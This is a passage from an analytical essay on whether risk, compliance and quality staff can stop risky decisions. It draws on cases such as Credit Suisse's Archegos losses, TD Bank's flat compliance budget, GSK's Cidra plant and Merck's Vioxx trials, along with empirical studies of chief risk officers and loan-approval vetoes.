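The bank's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate. Axios' *How Credit Suisse failed at basic risk management* (2021) lists seven units and committees that were supposed to monitor this kind of risk. The lawyers found "large, persistent limit breaches" on Archegos, according to The Trade's *Scathing report highlights internal failures relating to Archegos at Credit Suisse* (2021). The limits applied to potential exposure, an estimate of how much Archegos might come to owe if markets turned against it. The breaches continued through late 2020 and into 2021 without an effective response. Days before the default, the bank returned $2.4 billion of collateral to Archegos, according to Bloomberg.

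In the summary that Credit Suisse (2021) published, the lawyers at Paul, Weiss faulted both the business and the risk function, although they noted that some individuals had raised concerns appropriately. They also thought the risk function had too few experienced staff. But they found no fraud and stressed that the bank had the controls and processes it needed. An eighth committee would probably have changed nothing, since each of the seven bodies already watching may well have assumed that another would make the difficult call to the client.

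The people whose job was to limit the exposure were most likely captured by the business, because they tolerated the exposure for as long as the business did. Inexperience would have produced much the same record, though, and the two can reinforce each other because a junior risk manager has more reason to accept a senior trader's view of an important client.

Credit Suisse did not contest the findings. It removed nine executives, punished 23 people in all and recovered about $70 million in pay. But the lawyers who investigated worked for the bank's own board, and their report has gaps. US rules required a board or chief executive at the bank's swap-dealing units to review quarterly risk reports, and *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess* points out that the lawyers did not discuss this duty. The chief executive of the units that held the Archegos trades was also the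 whole bank's chief financial officer. If he had reviewed the reports, he could have taken the breaches to a senior risk committee he sat on.

### A fixed budget at TD Bank

At TD Bank, the US arm of a Canadian bank, the compliance staff had too little money to find the transactions they were supposed to stop. US law requires banks to monitor transactions for signs of money laundering and to report suspicious ones. According to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy*, senior executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which the budget was not to increase from year to year. The policy applied across the bank rather than to compliance alone. Prosecutors said the resulting failures lasted from January 2014 to October 2023.

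If a bank's transactions grew by 8% a year and its compliance budget stayed flat, after nine years it would have about half as much money to check each transaction, even before inflation. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the compliance staff's chance *E* of knowing the facts would fall every year. ASIS International's *TD Bank Pled Guilty* reports that TD's transaction monitoring stayed "effectively static" while criminals found new methods, and the bank postponed or cancelled projects that would have improved the monitoring. One criminal network left piles of cash on the bank's counters. Another allegedly withdrew from cash machines 40 to 50 times the daily limit for personal accounts.

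Federal regulators and the bank's internal auditors pointed out weaknesses in the monitoring, but the executives kept to the budget. This is the clearest case of starving a compliance department of funds, and it did not require hostility towards compliance. An executive who holds every department to the same budget may think this is fair, even though a compliance department's workload grows with the bank's business and its risks.

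In October 2024 TD pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to breaking the laws against money laundering, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.* The settlement with the department cost $1.8 billion. A banking regulator also capped the total assets of TD's US business. According to Financial Services Perspectives (2024), the cap might reduce the bank's value more than the penalties. Because TD admitted the charges, the facts of its case are less disputed than those of most of the others.

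### The vacancy at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank had no chief risk officer for most of 2022. It had invested heavily in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise, and rates rose fast that year. Its depositors were mostly technology companies backed by venture capital, and 94% of its deposits were uninsured. In March 2023 it announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and regulators closed the bank.

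Leaving the chief risk officer's post empty weakens a bank's risk function, but the vacancy probably explains less than it seems to. The bank bought most of the bonds in 2020 and 2021, when the post was filled, and no investigator has reported that anyone in it refused to approve the purchases. A strong officer in 2022 could have pressed the bank to sell sooner or protect itself against higher rates, though the bank would have taken a loss earlier. The bank's models did show too much risk from rising rates, but managers changed the models' assumptions, according to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review, as JPMorgan's managers had done.

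That review blamed the bank's board and managers first, but it also criticised the Federal Reserve's own supervisors for not doing enough about the weaknesses they identified (Federal Reserve, 2023). In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, presented the initial findings of another review, in which the consulting firm Starling concluded that supervisors knew, or should have known, about the bank's vulnerabilities as early as March 2022 (*Speech by Vice Chair for Supervision Bowman on initial findings*, 2026). Once (2026) reported in *Fed supervisors knew SVB was vulnerable — and failed to act* that examiners thought it personally safer to do nothing than to risk acting wrongly, and were unsure who could decide.

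The examiners fear intervening, whereas the usual worry is that reviewers refuse too much. An examiner who orders a profitable bank to change course has to defend the order immediately, to the bank and to superiors, while blame for inaction comes later, if at all, and falls on many people. An internal risk officer at a successful bank is in a similar position.

Starling's report rejected the 2023 review's argument that looser rules for mid-sized banks, following a 2018 law, had contributed to the slow supervision. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the new report "an embarrassing attempt to rewrite history" in the service of deregulation. According to Campbell (2026), in *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later*, the Federal Reserve has not released the full text, and the published findings mostly reassess three earlier government reviews. Outsiders cannot check how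 Starling reached its view of the 2018 law until the Federal Reserve releases the full text.

Bowman had already cut the Federal Reserve's supervision division by about 30%. Xiao (2026), in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry*, reported risk managers' warnings that US authorities were replacing supervisors with banks' own auditors, which could compromise the auditors' independence. If the risk managers are right, a risk officer who loses an argument inside a bank will have fewer people outside it to turn to.

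### What recurs, and what inquiries leave out

At Lehman, JPMorgan and Credit Suisse, the banks' own systems measured the excess risk and staff reported it. The reports had no automatic consequence, so trading continued unless somebody decided to stop it. The people best placed to decide were usually responsible for the profits or reported to someone who was. Aghion and Tirole's explanation, that those at the top lacked information, fits TD Bank and parts of HBOS, but not most of these losses.

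None of the six banks dissolved its risk or compliance function, probably because regulators would not have allowed it. Each bank could therefore show outsiders an organisation chart that included both functions. The accounting firm PwC endorsed HBOS's risk framework in 2004 on the condition that the group functions had "teeth", and whether they did turned out to matter more than the framework.

Inquiries cannot establish that ignoring limits and sidelining risk officers cause banks to fail, because governments and boards order inquiries only after something has gone wrong. Suppose that 120 of 200 banks routinely ignore breaches of their limits, and that this has no effect on whether they fail. If ten banks fail, investigators will on average find ignored breaches at six of them and will naturally blame the failures on those breaches. But nobody will investigate the 190 surviving banks, of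 which 114, also 60%, ignored breaches too.

Hindsight also makes risk staff look more perceptive in an inquiry's report than they seemed to their colleagues at the time. Investigators with millions of emails will look for the warnings that came true and have little reason to count those that proved groundless. The record also omits refusals that worked, because if a risk officer talked a bank's managers out of a disastrous trade in 2007, there was no disaster to prompt an inquiry.

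Archegos allows a rough comparison, because several banks had the same client in the same week. BDO's *Credit Suisse and the Archegos collapse* notes that some of them acted quickly enough to limit the damage, and Goldman Sachs's chief executive credited his bank's "prompt action". This makes it harder to argue that Credit Suisse was merely unlucky in its client. But the banks were selling many of the same shares, so those that sold first got better prices partly at the expense of the rest. Speed in the final days is also weak evidence of who could have refused the business a year earlier. Statistical studies that include the banks that survived can correct for some of this, but the researchers don't have access to the banks' internal emails.

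## Do banks with stronger risk officers take less risk?

In the years around the 2008 crisis, US banks whose risk officers had more pay and standing generally took less risk. But cautious banks may be more willing to appoint strong risk officers. When US rules made more banks set up a risk committee or appoint a chief risk officer, researchers found no resulting drop in risk. The best evidence that the power to refuse makes a difference comes from a European mortgage lender that required a risk manager's approval for some loans but not others.

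### Pay and standing before the crisis

Ellul and Yerramilli (2010), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored the risk functions of the 74 largest listed US bank holding companies, which held 78% of the banking system's assets. From company filings, they recorded whether each bank had a chief risk officer (CRO), whether the CRO was among the five best-paid executives, and how the CRO's pay compared with the chief executive's. They also recorded how often the board committee responsible for risk met and whether its members had banking experience. Their Risk Management Index combines these measures into one number, giving the most weight to those that vary most closely together. A bank scores high if its CRO earns nearly as much as the chief executive and its committee is made up of former bankers and meets every month.

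Banks with a high index in 2006 held fewer mortgage securities that lacked government backing, traded fewer derivatives and had a smaller share of bad loans in 2007 and 2008. Their stock also did slightly better, though the evidence for this was weak.

Ellul and Yerramilli then followed the banks from 2000 to 2008, using share and option prices to measure risk. When a bank's index rose by one standard deviation, its share price volatility fell by about 0.6 standard deviations the following year, and so did its losses on the stock market's worst days. This is a large effect for a change in pay, job titles and committee meetings. If risk follows a bell curve, a fall of that size would make a bank in the middle of the field less risky than about 73% of banks.

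None of the index's components records whether a CRO ever refused anything. High pay may show that a bank values its CRO's judgement, but it may also reward a CRO for helping the business grow. Ellul and Yerramilli cite a similar result by Keys and colleagues (2009), who found fewer defaults on mortgages from lenders whose risk managers received a larger share of top executives' pay.

Whom the CRO reports to may also matter. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance During the Financial Crisis* (Aebi, Sabato and Schmid, 2010) covers 372 US banks, but has data on reporting lines for at most 85 of them. Between July 2007 and December 2008, banks whose CRO reported directly to the board had higher share returns and profits than the others, and banks whose CRO reported to the chief executive had lower ones. Most of the paper's other measures, which included whether a bank had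 a risk committee, had no clear relation to performance.

Aebi and colleagues suggest that chief executives often care most about growth, so a CRO who reports to one has a boss with conflicting interests. At HBOS, Paul Moore wanted a direct line to a non-executive director for much the same reason. But the study's sample is small, and returns over 18 months are an imperfect measure of risk-taking, since a reckless bank may be lucky in one crisis.

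*Risk Taking by Banks* (Brandão Marques, Oppers and colleagues, 2014), a study for the International Monetary Fund, made similar comparisons across countries. It reported that banks took less risk if their directors were independent of management, if pay depended more on long-term performance, or if large institutions owned more of the shares. The level of executives' pay had no consistent relation to risk. The study also tested whether a bank had a risk committee and whether its chief risk officer sat on the board, but neither measure shows what the risk officer could stop.

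The IMF's result on independent directors seems to conflict with Aebi and colleagues' finding that US banks with more independent boards did no better in the crisis and sometimes worse. Both findings could be true. Aebi and colleagues cite research showing that banks with such boards raised more new capital during the crisis, which protected lenders at the expense of existing shareholders.

### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

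Imagine 50 cautious banks, where 2% of loans go bad, and 50 bold ones, where 4% do. Their risk officers have no influence on these figures. Forty of the cautious banks appoint a strong CRO, but only ten of the bold ones do. Bad loans then average 2.4% at banks with a strong CRO and 3.6% at the rest. A researcher would find a bad-loan rate a third lower at the banks with strong CROs, even though the CROs had changed nothing.

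The bias can also run the other way, because a bank in a dangerous business has more reason to hire a strong risk officer. This could hide a real benefit of having one. Stulz, Tompkins and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?*, found some evidence of this bias. In 2006, large, complex banks and those with thinner capital were more likely to have a risk committee.

Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with the problem by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes permanent differences in caution between banks but not changes in a bank's caution. For example, a new chief executive might promote the CRO and sell the riskiest assets in the same year, and the comparison would attribute the fall in risk to the promotion. They therefore also used each bank's history from at least three years earlier to predict its current index, and the relation with lower risk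 remained.

The version of their paper published in 2013 covers more years and adds a further check. As Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019) describe in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, the check uses changes in the index at similar banks to predict changes at each bank. The idea is that a bank may strengthen its risk function because its rivals have, rather than because its own appetite for risk has changed. The published version again links a stronger risk function to lower risk. But rivals face the same economy and the same regulators, so whatever led them to strengthen their risk functions may also have led the bank to cut its risks. These checks make it less likely that selection explains the whole result, but they can't rule it out.

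### A cut-off at a mortgage lender

A fixed rule about which cases need approval avoids much of the selection problem. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, studied about 75,000 mortgage applications to a large European bank between 2008 and 2011. A loan officer entered the applicant's details, and the bank's software produced a rating from 1 (best) to 12. Loan officers could approve most applications alone. Riskier ones went to a risk manager, who read the documents, questioned the loan officer by email or telephone, and made the final decision. This is an example of required assent, in which a proposal cannot proceed until the veto holder approves it.

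At first, only loans larger than the value of the property needed a risk manager's approval. In May 2009, the bank extended the rule to some smaller loans, including loans of 90–100% of the property's value to applicants rated 6, 7 or 8. Applicants rated 5 could still borrow that much without a risk manager's involvement. The figures that Berg gives for loans of this size show what happened on either side of the new cut-off:

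| Period | Who needed approval | Defaults within two years, rating 5 | Defaults within two years, rating 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2008 – April 2009 | Neither group | 9.36% | 14.15% |
| May 2009 – September 2011 | Rating 6 only | 4.36% | 2.54% |

Before the change, applicants with the worse rating, 6, defaulted about 1.5 times as often as those with the better rating. Afterwards, they defaulted less often than the better-rated group. Defaults fell in both groups as the economy improved, but if the old ratio had continued, about 6.6% of the loans to applicants rated 6 would have defaulted instead of 2.54%.

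Berg's full analysis uses two methods. A difference-in-differences estimate compares the change in defaults among loans that newly needed approval with the change among loans whose treatment stayed the same, and gives a reduction of almost 60% in the odds of default. A regression discontinuity estimate compares loans just on either side of the cut-off, where applicants should be very similar, and gives a reduction of 66%, or 2.8 percentage points. Berg confirmed with the bank's staff that they did not use the cut-off for anything else, such as setting interest rates.

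The risk managers approved about 80% of the applications they received. Refusing every fifth application at random would not change the default rate, so the risk managers must have lowered it by picking out bad loans or by discouraging loan officers from putting them forward. In one case, a risk manager refused a loan after noticing that the applicant's rental income appeared twice in the application. In another, a young couple with temporary jobs and no savings to put down wanted to borrow €500,000. The risk manager asked for their CVs and approved the loan because their education and work experience suggested that their income would last.

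In a 2014 talk, Berg compared the risk manager to the devil's advocate, the Catholic official who argued against proposed saints. This official knew no more than anyone else and rarely blocked a candidate, but his presence made others behave properly. The deterrent effect in Landier, Sraer and Thesmar's model of traders works the same way.

Opposing incentives seem to explain the result better than superior skill. The bank paid loan officers according to the volume they lent, while risk managers received a fixed salary and took the blame for excessive defaults. Berg found that risk managers' approval helped no less when the loan officer was experienced. It should have helped less if it worked mainly by making up for loan officers' inexperience. The bank also expected risk managers to approve a certain share of applications, which discouraged them from refusing everything.

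Loan officers sometimes bypassed the check by altering an applicant's details until the software no longer sent the application to a risk manager. Berg could see the details they had first entered, and correcting for the changes reduced the estimated effect from 3.3 to 2.9 percentage points in one version of his analysis. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) studied a larger sample of almost 250,000 retail loan applications and found that loan officers paid by volume often manipulated ratings, even when the ratings used only hard data such as income. A cut-off therefore works best if the people who want approval cannot choose the numbers that go into it.

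Refusing loans reduces defaults, but it can still leave a bank worse off because some of the refused borrowers would have repaid. In a rough calculation in the 2014 version of his paper, Berg estimated that 15% of the refused loans would have defaulted within two years, though his formula gives 10%. At 10%, about 5% would default each year. The bank expected to recover 69% of the money when loans of this kind defaulted, so it would lose about 1.5% of the amount lent each year, compared with a profit margin of about 1%. The refusals still save the bank money, but less than the fall in defaults suggests.

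### When the law required risk officers

The Dodd-Frank Act, the US banking reform of 2010, required listed banks with at least $10 billion in assets to have a board risk committee. Later rules under the act required banks with at least $50 billion to have a chief risk officer too. Some banks already had these arrangements and others had to introduce them, so Balasubramanyan and colleagues used the requirements as a natural experiment.

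The main comparison for risk committees covered 52 banks, 14 of which had no such committee when the act passed. Risk, measured by the volatility of the bank's shares, fell in both groups after 2010, but it did not fall more at the banks that had to set up a committee. The researchers also compared banks just above and below the $10 billion threshold and again found no significant effect.

The evidence on CROs is much thinner, because only four banks had to appoint one. Their volatility rose relative to the other banks by about 23% of the typical level, but this result disappeared when the researchers left out 2008 and 2009. They also noted that risk had risen more during the crisis at banks that already had a committee or a CRO. Risk at those banks had further to fall afterwards, which would make the new rules look less effective than they were.

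The published version, *Impact of risk oversight functions on bank risk*, reaches the same conclusion. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023), a summary by the same researchers, reports that they extended the data to 2018 and ran 120 tests with several measures of risk. The new committee or CRO was associated with significantly lower risk in 3% of the tests, significantly higher risk in 14%, and no significant change in 83%. This is strong evidence against a large reduction in risk, but with so few affected banks, the tests could easily miss a small one.

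Balasubramanyan and colleagues suggest that banks may have filled the new positions without giving them any power. Alternatively, closer attention to risk may have led some banks to take less risk and others to take more. They also counted how often banks used the word "risk" in their annual reports. The average rose from 170 in 2005 to 322 in 2015, as Meyer and Rowan would expect, since talking about risk was easier than changing how much of it a bank took. But the count rose no faster at the banks that had to create a committee or appoint a CRO.

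Stulz and colleagues, using data from 2003 to 2018, also found no drop in risk at banks that set up a committee because of the act. Banks that had chosen to set one up before 2010 had smaller losses on their worst days, although their shares were more volatile overall. Banks whose committee members had expertise in risk also had fewer bad loans and earned more for the risk they took. Bad loans were lower by 0.25% of assets at banks where half the committee had such expertise than at banks where no member did, a large difference when bad loans averaged 0.5%. But banks choose whether to recruit experts, so this comparison has the same selection problem.

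Even a voluntary risk committee does not reliably reduce risk. Large banks that already had a risk committee in 2006 did no better during the crisis than those without one, according to Stulz and colleagues. Hines and Peters (2015), cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, studied financial institutions that formed risk committees voluntarily between 1994 and 2008 and concluded that the effect was largely symbolic.

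Stulz and colleagues also interviewed the chairs of 19 risk committees, 14 of them at banks. The chairs said their committees spent about half their meeting time on regulatory matters. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5, they rated the frequency of disagreements with management over risk policy at 1.7 on average. Stulz and colleagues concluded from the interviews that the committees actively monitored management and did not just approve its proposals. However, the chairs were describing their own work, and rare disagreement is as hard to interpret as a CRO's record of zero vetoes.

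### Risk officers who favoured risk

A CRO could also make a bank riskier. In *The Hazards of Expert Control*, Pernell, Jung and Dobbin (2017) examined the use of derivatives at the 157 largest US banks between 1995 and 2010. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, banks with a CRO were substantially more likely to use riskier kinds, such as credit derivatives and privately negotiated swaps and options, but no more likely to use older and safer kinds, such as futures.

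The three sociologists offer two explanations. The first is that bank leaders worried less about disasters during the boom of the 1990s, and risk managers lost influence. The risk managers responded by presenting themselves as experts in earning the highest return for a given amount of risk, and derivatives suited that purpose. The second explanation is what researchers call moral licensing. Once a bank had appointed a CRO, other managers may have felt that someone else was dealing with risk and become less careful themselves.

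If the first explanation is right, the CROs were captured through their professional beliefs, and no one needed to pressure or bribe them. They could have had considerable authority and used it to approve more derivatives.

Selection is a problem here too, since a bank planning to expand in derivatives would have had good reason to appoint a CRO first. Holding more derivatives also does not prove that a bank took more risk overall, because banks use swaps to hedge against changes in interest rates as well as to speculate. Pernell noted that many Canadian banks appointed CROs before the crisis and had far less trouble with derivatives, so a CRO does not always have this effect.

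Ellul and Yerramilli, by contrast, found that banks with a high index traded fewer derivatives. The findings may differ because the researchers measured different things. Pernell and her colleagues compared banks with and without a CRO. Ellul and Yerramilli counted a chief credit or compliance officer with bank-wide responsibility as a CRO, and under that definition every bank in their sample had one by 2008. Much of the variation in their index therefore came from pay, experience and how often committees met.

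### A title or a power to refuse?

One way to reconcile these results is that risk officers reduce risk more through power over particular decisions than through their titles. The mortgage lender's risk managers had no seat on the board, but loan officers could not make certain loans without them, and defaults fell by more than half. US banks that had to create a committee or appoint a CRO met the rules, but their risk did not measurably change.

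The comparison is suggestive, but the two settings differ in more than how much power risk managers have. Berg measured defaults on the loans that risk managers had reviewed. A bank's share price depends on thousands of decisions and on the economy, so even a CRO who stopped several bad deals might have no visible effect on it. Ellul and Yerramilli's results also don't fully fit the explanation, because they found large differences between banks without measuring whether risk officers had the right to refuse a deal. A well-paid CRO may have enough real authority to stop a deal even without a written right to do so.

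The effect of a risk officer's power also depends on what the officer uses it for. Pernell thinks that banks gave their new CROs much more power, but that the CROs used it to seek higher returns. In his 2015 review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, Ellul concluded that a strong risk function can limit the danger of extreme losses if it suits the bank's business model and culture. At the mortgage lender, risk managers had a reason to look for bad loans because they earned a fixed salary and were blamed for defaults.

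Commercial pressure was probably also weaker at the mortgage lender than in the cases that inquiries describe. The loans that needed approval averaged about €139,000, so a refusal cost the bank little, and defaults within two years showed whether the risk managers were right. The bank had also just tightened its lending standards, so senior managers presumably wanted more refusals. A risk manager who tried to turn away a client as important as Archegos was to Credit Suisse would have had none of these advantages.

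A more direct test would compare risk-taking at banks whose CROs can veto large transactions with risk-taking at similar banks whose CROs can only advise, and see whether the difference grows or disappears in a boom. Researchers could possibly do this with the veto records that the ECB encourages banks to keep, if supervisors let them use those records.

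## What happens when a drug company's quality or safety staff say no?

Under US law, a drug company can't sell a batch until its quality staff approve it, which gives them a veto much like the one the mortgage lender's risk managers had. The outside experts on a clinical trial's safety board can only advise the company to stop the trial. Yet Pfizer and Merck both stopped trials of very valuable drugs when safety boards recommended it, while managers at GlaxoSmithKline's plant in Cidra, Puerto Rico, kept shipping drugs against a quality manager's advice.

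### The power to reject a batch

Section 211.22 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR), requires every drug maker to have a quality unit with the power to reject drugs. The unit must also approve any procedure that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity, and check production records to make sure that someone has fully investigated every error. The company must give the unit adequate laboratories and put its duties in writing. If a contractor makes the drug, the unit must still approve or reject it.

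This is required assent, backed by law. But the company appoints the unit's staff, pays them and decides whom they report to, and section 211.22 does nothing to stop the company from dismissing them. It also does not mention closing a plant or recalling drugs already sold. An executive who dislikes the unit's decisions can therefore appoint a new head of quality. (In the European Union, a named individual called the Qualified Person has to certify each batch.)

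A plant can also avoid rejecting a batch without anyone overruling the quality unit. When a sample fails a test, the drug may be faulty or the laboratory may have made a mistake. US rules require a full investigation unless staff can document a laboratory error, so staff under pressure to release drugs will be tempted to blame the laboratory. Suppose 100 batches fail a test, 60 because of laboratory errors and 40 because the drug is faulty. If chemists can prove 50 of the errors, the other 50 batches need a full investigation. If they write "laboratory error" on 90 reports, with or without proof, only ten batches get a full investigation, and at least 30 faulty batches can go out with the quality unit's approval.

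### Cheryl Eckard's warnings at Cidra

Cheryl Eckard was a manager of global quality assurance at GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). Her account comes mainly from the *Third Amended Complaint*, which her lawyers, Getnick & Getnick, filed in a lawsuit on the US government's behalf. GSK denies her allegations. In July 2002 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent GSK's Cidra plant a formal warning letter listing faults that included the release of an antibiotic ointment, Bactroban, that contained microorganisms. The FDA also told GSK that it would not approve two new drugs made there, the diabetes treatment Avandamet and the antibiotic Factive, until it had reinspected the plant. In August GSK put Eckard in charge of a team of more than 100 people to prepare the plant for the reinspection.

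A week later, one of Cidra's quality managers described problems that the FDA had missed. Staff had found nine cases of different tablets mixed together at the plant. Yet when patients and pharmacists complained of similar mix-ups, Cidra had told the FDA that these could not have happened there. The plant was also late with 283 investigations of manufacturing errors. Eckard called GSK's vice president for quality in North America and urged the company to stop all shipments, halt production for two weeks and inform the FDA. The next day she repeated this to the senior vice president for global quality. Neither stopped the plant, and Eckard had no authority to do so herself.

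Cidra was GSK's most important plant and made $5.5 billion worth of products. If that is a yearly figure, two weeks' output was worth about $210 million, though the plant could have made up some of it later. Telling the FDA about the mix-ups might also have delayed Avandamet, which the FDA approved in October 2002. By Eckard's account, the plant then disbanded the teams she had been coordinating.

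The two executives she called ran quality, not production. They may have adopted the production side's priorities, which would be capture, or they may have sincerely thought a shutdown was excessive. GSK points out that it had been working with the FDA to improve the plant since 2001, before Eckard arrived.

The complaint also describes problems in Cidra's own quality unit. In early 2003 the plant replaced its director of quality with the director of tablet manufacturing and packaging. It told the FDA that it had hired 23 quality staff, more than the 17 it had promised, but did not mention that many experienced ones had resigned. Consultants who reviewed about 500 of its laboratory investigations disagreed with at least 30, or 6%, and Eckard alleges that the plant often blamed the laboratory without proof. In February 2003 she and two other auditors from headquarters listed questions about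 Kytril, an injection for nausea, that the plant had to settle before making any more, but the plant made more without settling them. If the complaint is accurate, managers at this one factory denied quality staff the resources they needed, bypassed them and overruled them.

In April 2003 Eckard sent seven managers a memo on the plant's worst risks, and none of them replied. GSK made her redundant the following month. She had briefly shown interest in a voluntary redundancy scheme in March but changed her mind. GSK said it was downsizing, according to CBS News' *Glaxo Whistle-Blower Lawsuit*, and it denies retaliating. According to the complaint, however, GSK's global quality staff carried out an audit in June 2003, after Eckard had left, and called for an immediate halt to production of the Kytril injection because of contamination.

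Eckard called the FDA in August 2003, and by October the agency was investigating the plant. The FDA later seized all stocks of two Cidra drugs and required outside oversight of the plant, as Getnick & Getnick's *Pharmaceuticals* recounts. In 2010 a GSK subsidiary agreed to plead guilty to a felony for distributing adulterated drugs. The criminal penalty and civil settlement totaled $750 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *GlaxoSmithKline to Plead Guilty & Pay $750 Million*.

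"Adulterated" is a legal term that covers any drug not made according to good manufacturing practice, even if a particular tablet is sound. Prosecutors found no evidence that the batches had harmed patients. GSK said it regretted how it had run the Cidra plant, but that it closed the plant in 2009 because demand for the medicines made there was falling.

A GSK executive told CBS News that all of the company's roughly 80 plants had the same quality system, but that Cidra had applied it much less effectively. If so, quality staff had the same written powers at every plant, and a lack of formal authority cannot explain what went wrong at Cidra. GSK had an interest in presenting the plant as an exception, but as of 2010 none of its plants had received an FDA warning letter since Cidra's.

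### False statements at Ranbaxy

A quality unit's authority is of little use if the test results it sees are false, because a reviewer who reads invented figures will approve the batch in good faith.

Dinesh Thakur was director of research information and project management at the Indian drug maker Ranbaxy, according to *Ranbaxy Settlement Signals Expansion of FCA Actions against Generic Drug Manufacturers* (2013). That post would not normally carry the power to reject a batch. Associated Press' *Drug manufacturer agrees to $500 million penalty* (2013) reported that he said the company knew of problems and that its failure to correct them left him "no choice but to alert healthcare authorities". In 2007 he sued on the US government's behalf, accusing Ranbaxy of knowingly giving the FDA false information.

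In 2008 the FDA barred Ranbaxy from selling about 30 drugs in the United States, and in 2009 it accused the company of falsifying data and test results in its drug applications, according to Business Standard. In May 2013 Ranbaxy's US subsidiary pleaded guilty to seven felonies as part of a $500 million settlement. Three of the charges were for adulterating drugs at two Indian plants and four were for knowingly making false statements to the FDA, International Business Times reported. The company also admitted failing to file required reports. Ranbaxy said that the conduct had occurred several years earlier and that its current managers had cooperated fully with the investigation, according to Skadden's *Ranbaxy Resolves Criminal and Civil Charges Through Record Settlement* (2013).

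The guilty plea is strong evidence of what Ranbaxy told the FDA but much weaker evidence of how managers responded to Thakur's warnings, which is known largely from his own account. Going outside the company did not bring a quick result either. The civil settlement covered claims for payment up to September 2010, three years after he sued.

### Trial boards and the companies that appoint them

A safety board usually sees results that the company's managers do not, as in the torcetrapib trial. Neither Eckard nor Thakur had that advantage. Board members also have careers outside the company, typically at hospitals and universities.

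But the company running the trial, known as the sponsor, sets up the board, as King & Spalding's *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Use of Data Monitoring Committees* (2024) explains. The sponsor also normally pays the members, and it can disregard their recommendation. For most trials, the sponsor can choose not to have a board. FDA rules require one only for emergency studies of patients who cannot give consent, according to Hall Render's *Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024).

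Ignoring a board's advice would still be risky for a sponsor. If patients kept dying after the board had recommended stopping, the sponsor would have to explain to regulators, and probably to juries, why it carried on. A lot therefore depends on whether a trial has a board and what that board recommends, as three of Merck's trials of one painkiller show.

### The Vioxx trials

Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in May 1999. Its VIGOR trial, which ended in March 2000, compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller. Heart attacks were five times as common on Vioxx, according to the Senate Finance Committee.

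VIGOR's five-member safety board saw the gap in heart problems between the Vioxx and naproxen groups grow during the trial. At its last meeting, in December 1999, it decided that the problems were not serious enough to stop the trial. Health Care Renewal's *Allegations of Conflicts of Interest* (2006) summarises a National Public Radio investigation and quotes the board's explanation that its members could not tell whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks, naproxen was preventing them, or both.

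This was a real difficulty, because VIGOR had no placebo group. But if Vioxx had been harmless, naproxen would have had to prevent four in every five heart attacks to produce the final result. Curt Furberg, a professor at Wake Forest University, pointed to a lack of evidence that naproxen protected the heart at all. He and other experts thought the trial should have stopped early, although they were judging in retrospect, and the board had seen fewer cases than were in the final count.

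The board asked Merck to analyse the heart problems as soon as possible, but Merck wanted to wait. When the board's chairman, the rheumatologist Michael Weinblatt, insisted, Merck proposed to analyse only those reported at least a month before the trial ended, and Weinblatt agreed. So the published results left out three of the 20 heart attacks on Vioxx, which reduced the ratio from about five to a little over four. But Schnitzer, a researcher who had run trials of similar drugs, said in Pharm Exec's *Thought Leader* that the board itself chose the cut-off date.

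Weinblatt and his wife owned $73,000 of Merck stock when he became chairman. Soon after agreeing to the cut-off, while some patients were still taking the trial drugs, he signed a $60,000 contract to advise Merck for 12 days over two years. He said that he had exercised independent medical judgement and that the board had completed its task before he signed.

The contract came after the board decided not to stop the trial, so it could have influenced that decision only if he expected it. The contract alone does not show that he did. Tirole's argument about favours suggests that if a company often hires the chairmen of its safety boards afterwards, a chairman has a reason to stay on good terms with it, even if nobody offers anything.

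A Merck employee also attended every meeting of the board, including its private deliberations, and wrote the minutes. A lawyer for Merck said her presence did not stifle discussion, but any member who wanted to criticise the company had to do so in front of her.

Vioxx stayed on the market after Merck gave the VIGOR results to the FDA in June 2000, and the warning on the drug's label did not change until April 2002. Researchers later pooled data from Vioxx trials and found that, by June 2001, the data already showed a 35% higher risk of a cardiovascular event or death, according to Mount Sinai's *Trial Data Conclude That Cardiovascular Risks Associated with Vioxx*.

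Merck was also testing whether Vioxx could delay Alzheimer's disease, in a trial that had no safety board. In July 2001 Merck sent the FDA data showing 29 deaths among 1,067 patients on Vioxx and 17 among 1,075 on a placebo. Researchers quoted by Medical Xpress (2008) judged that a board would have stopped the trial early. Without one, the only people who could compare the two groups worked for Merck, and they did not see a safety problem. The researchers were judging in hindsight, but Merck could have had an outside opinion at the time for very little money.

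Merck hoped the APPROVe trial would show that Vioxx prevented precancerous growths in the colon, which would have given the drug another use. Instead, The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain* reports that 46 patients on Vioxx had a serious event caused by a blood clot, compared with 26 on a placebo, and that the difference appeared only after 18 months of treatment. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it in September 2004. Merck stopped the trial and went well beyond that advice by withdrawing Vioxx from sale worldwide. Vioxx was earning $2.5 billion a year, and Merck's shares fell sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*. As with torcetrapib, the company accepted a board's advice at enormous cost.

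VIGOR's final result was harder to attribute to chance than APPROVe's. If two equally large groups have the same risk, 24 heart attacks will split at least as unevenly as VIGOR's 20 to 4 about once in 650 trials. A split at least as uneven as APPROVe's 46 to 26 will occur about once in 40. APPROVe was more persuasive because it compared the drug with a placebo, so no other drug could explain the difference. The sponsor chooses the comparison drug before the board sees any data, and that choice may affect how firmly the board can object.

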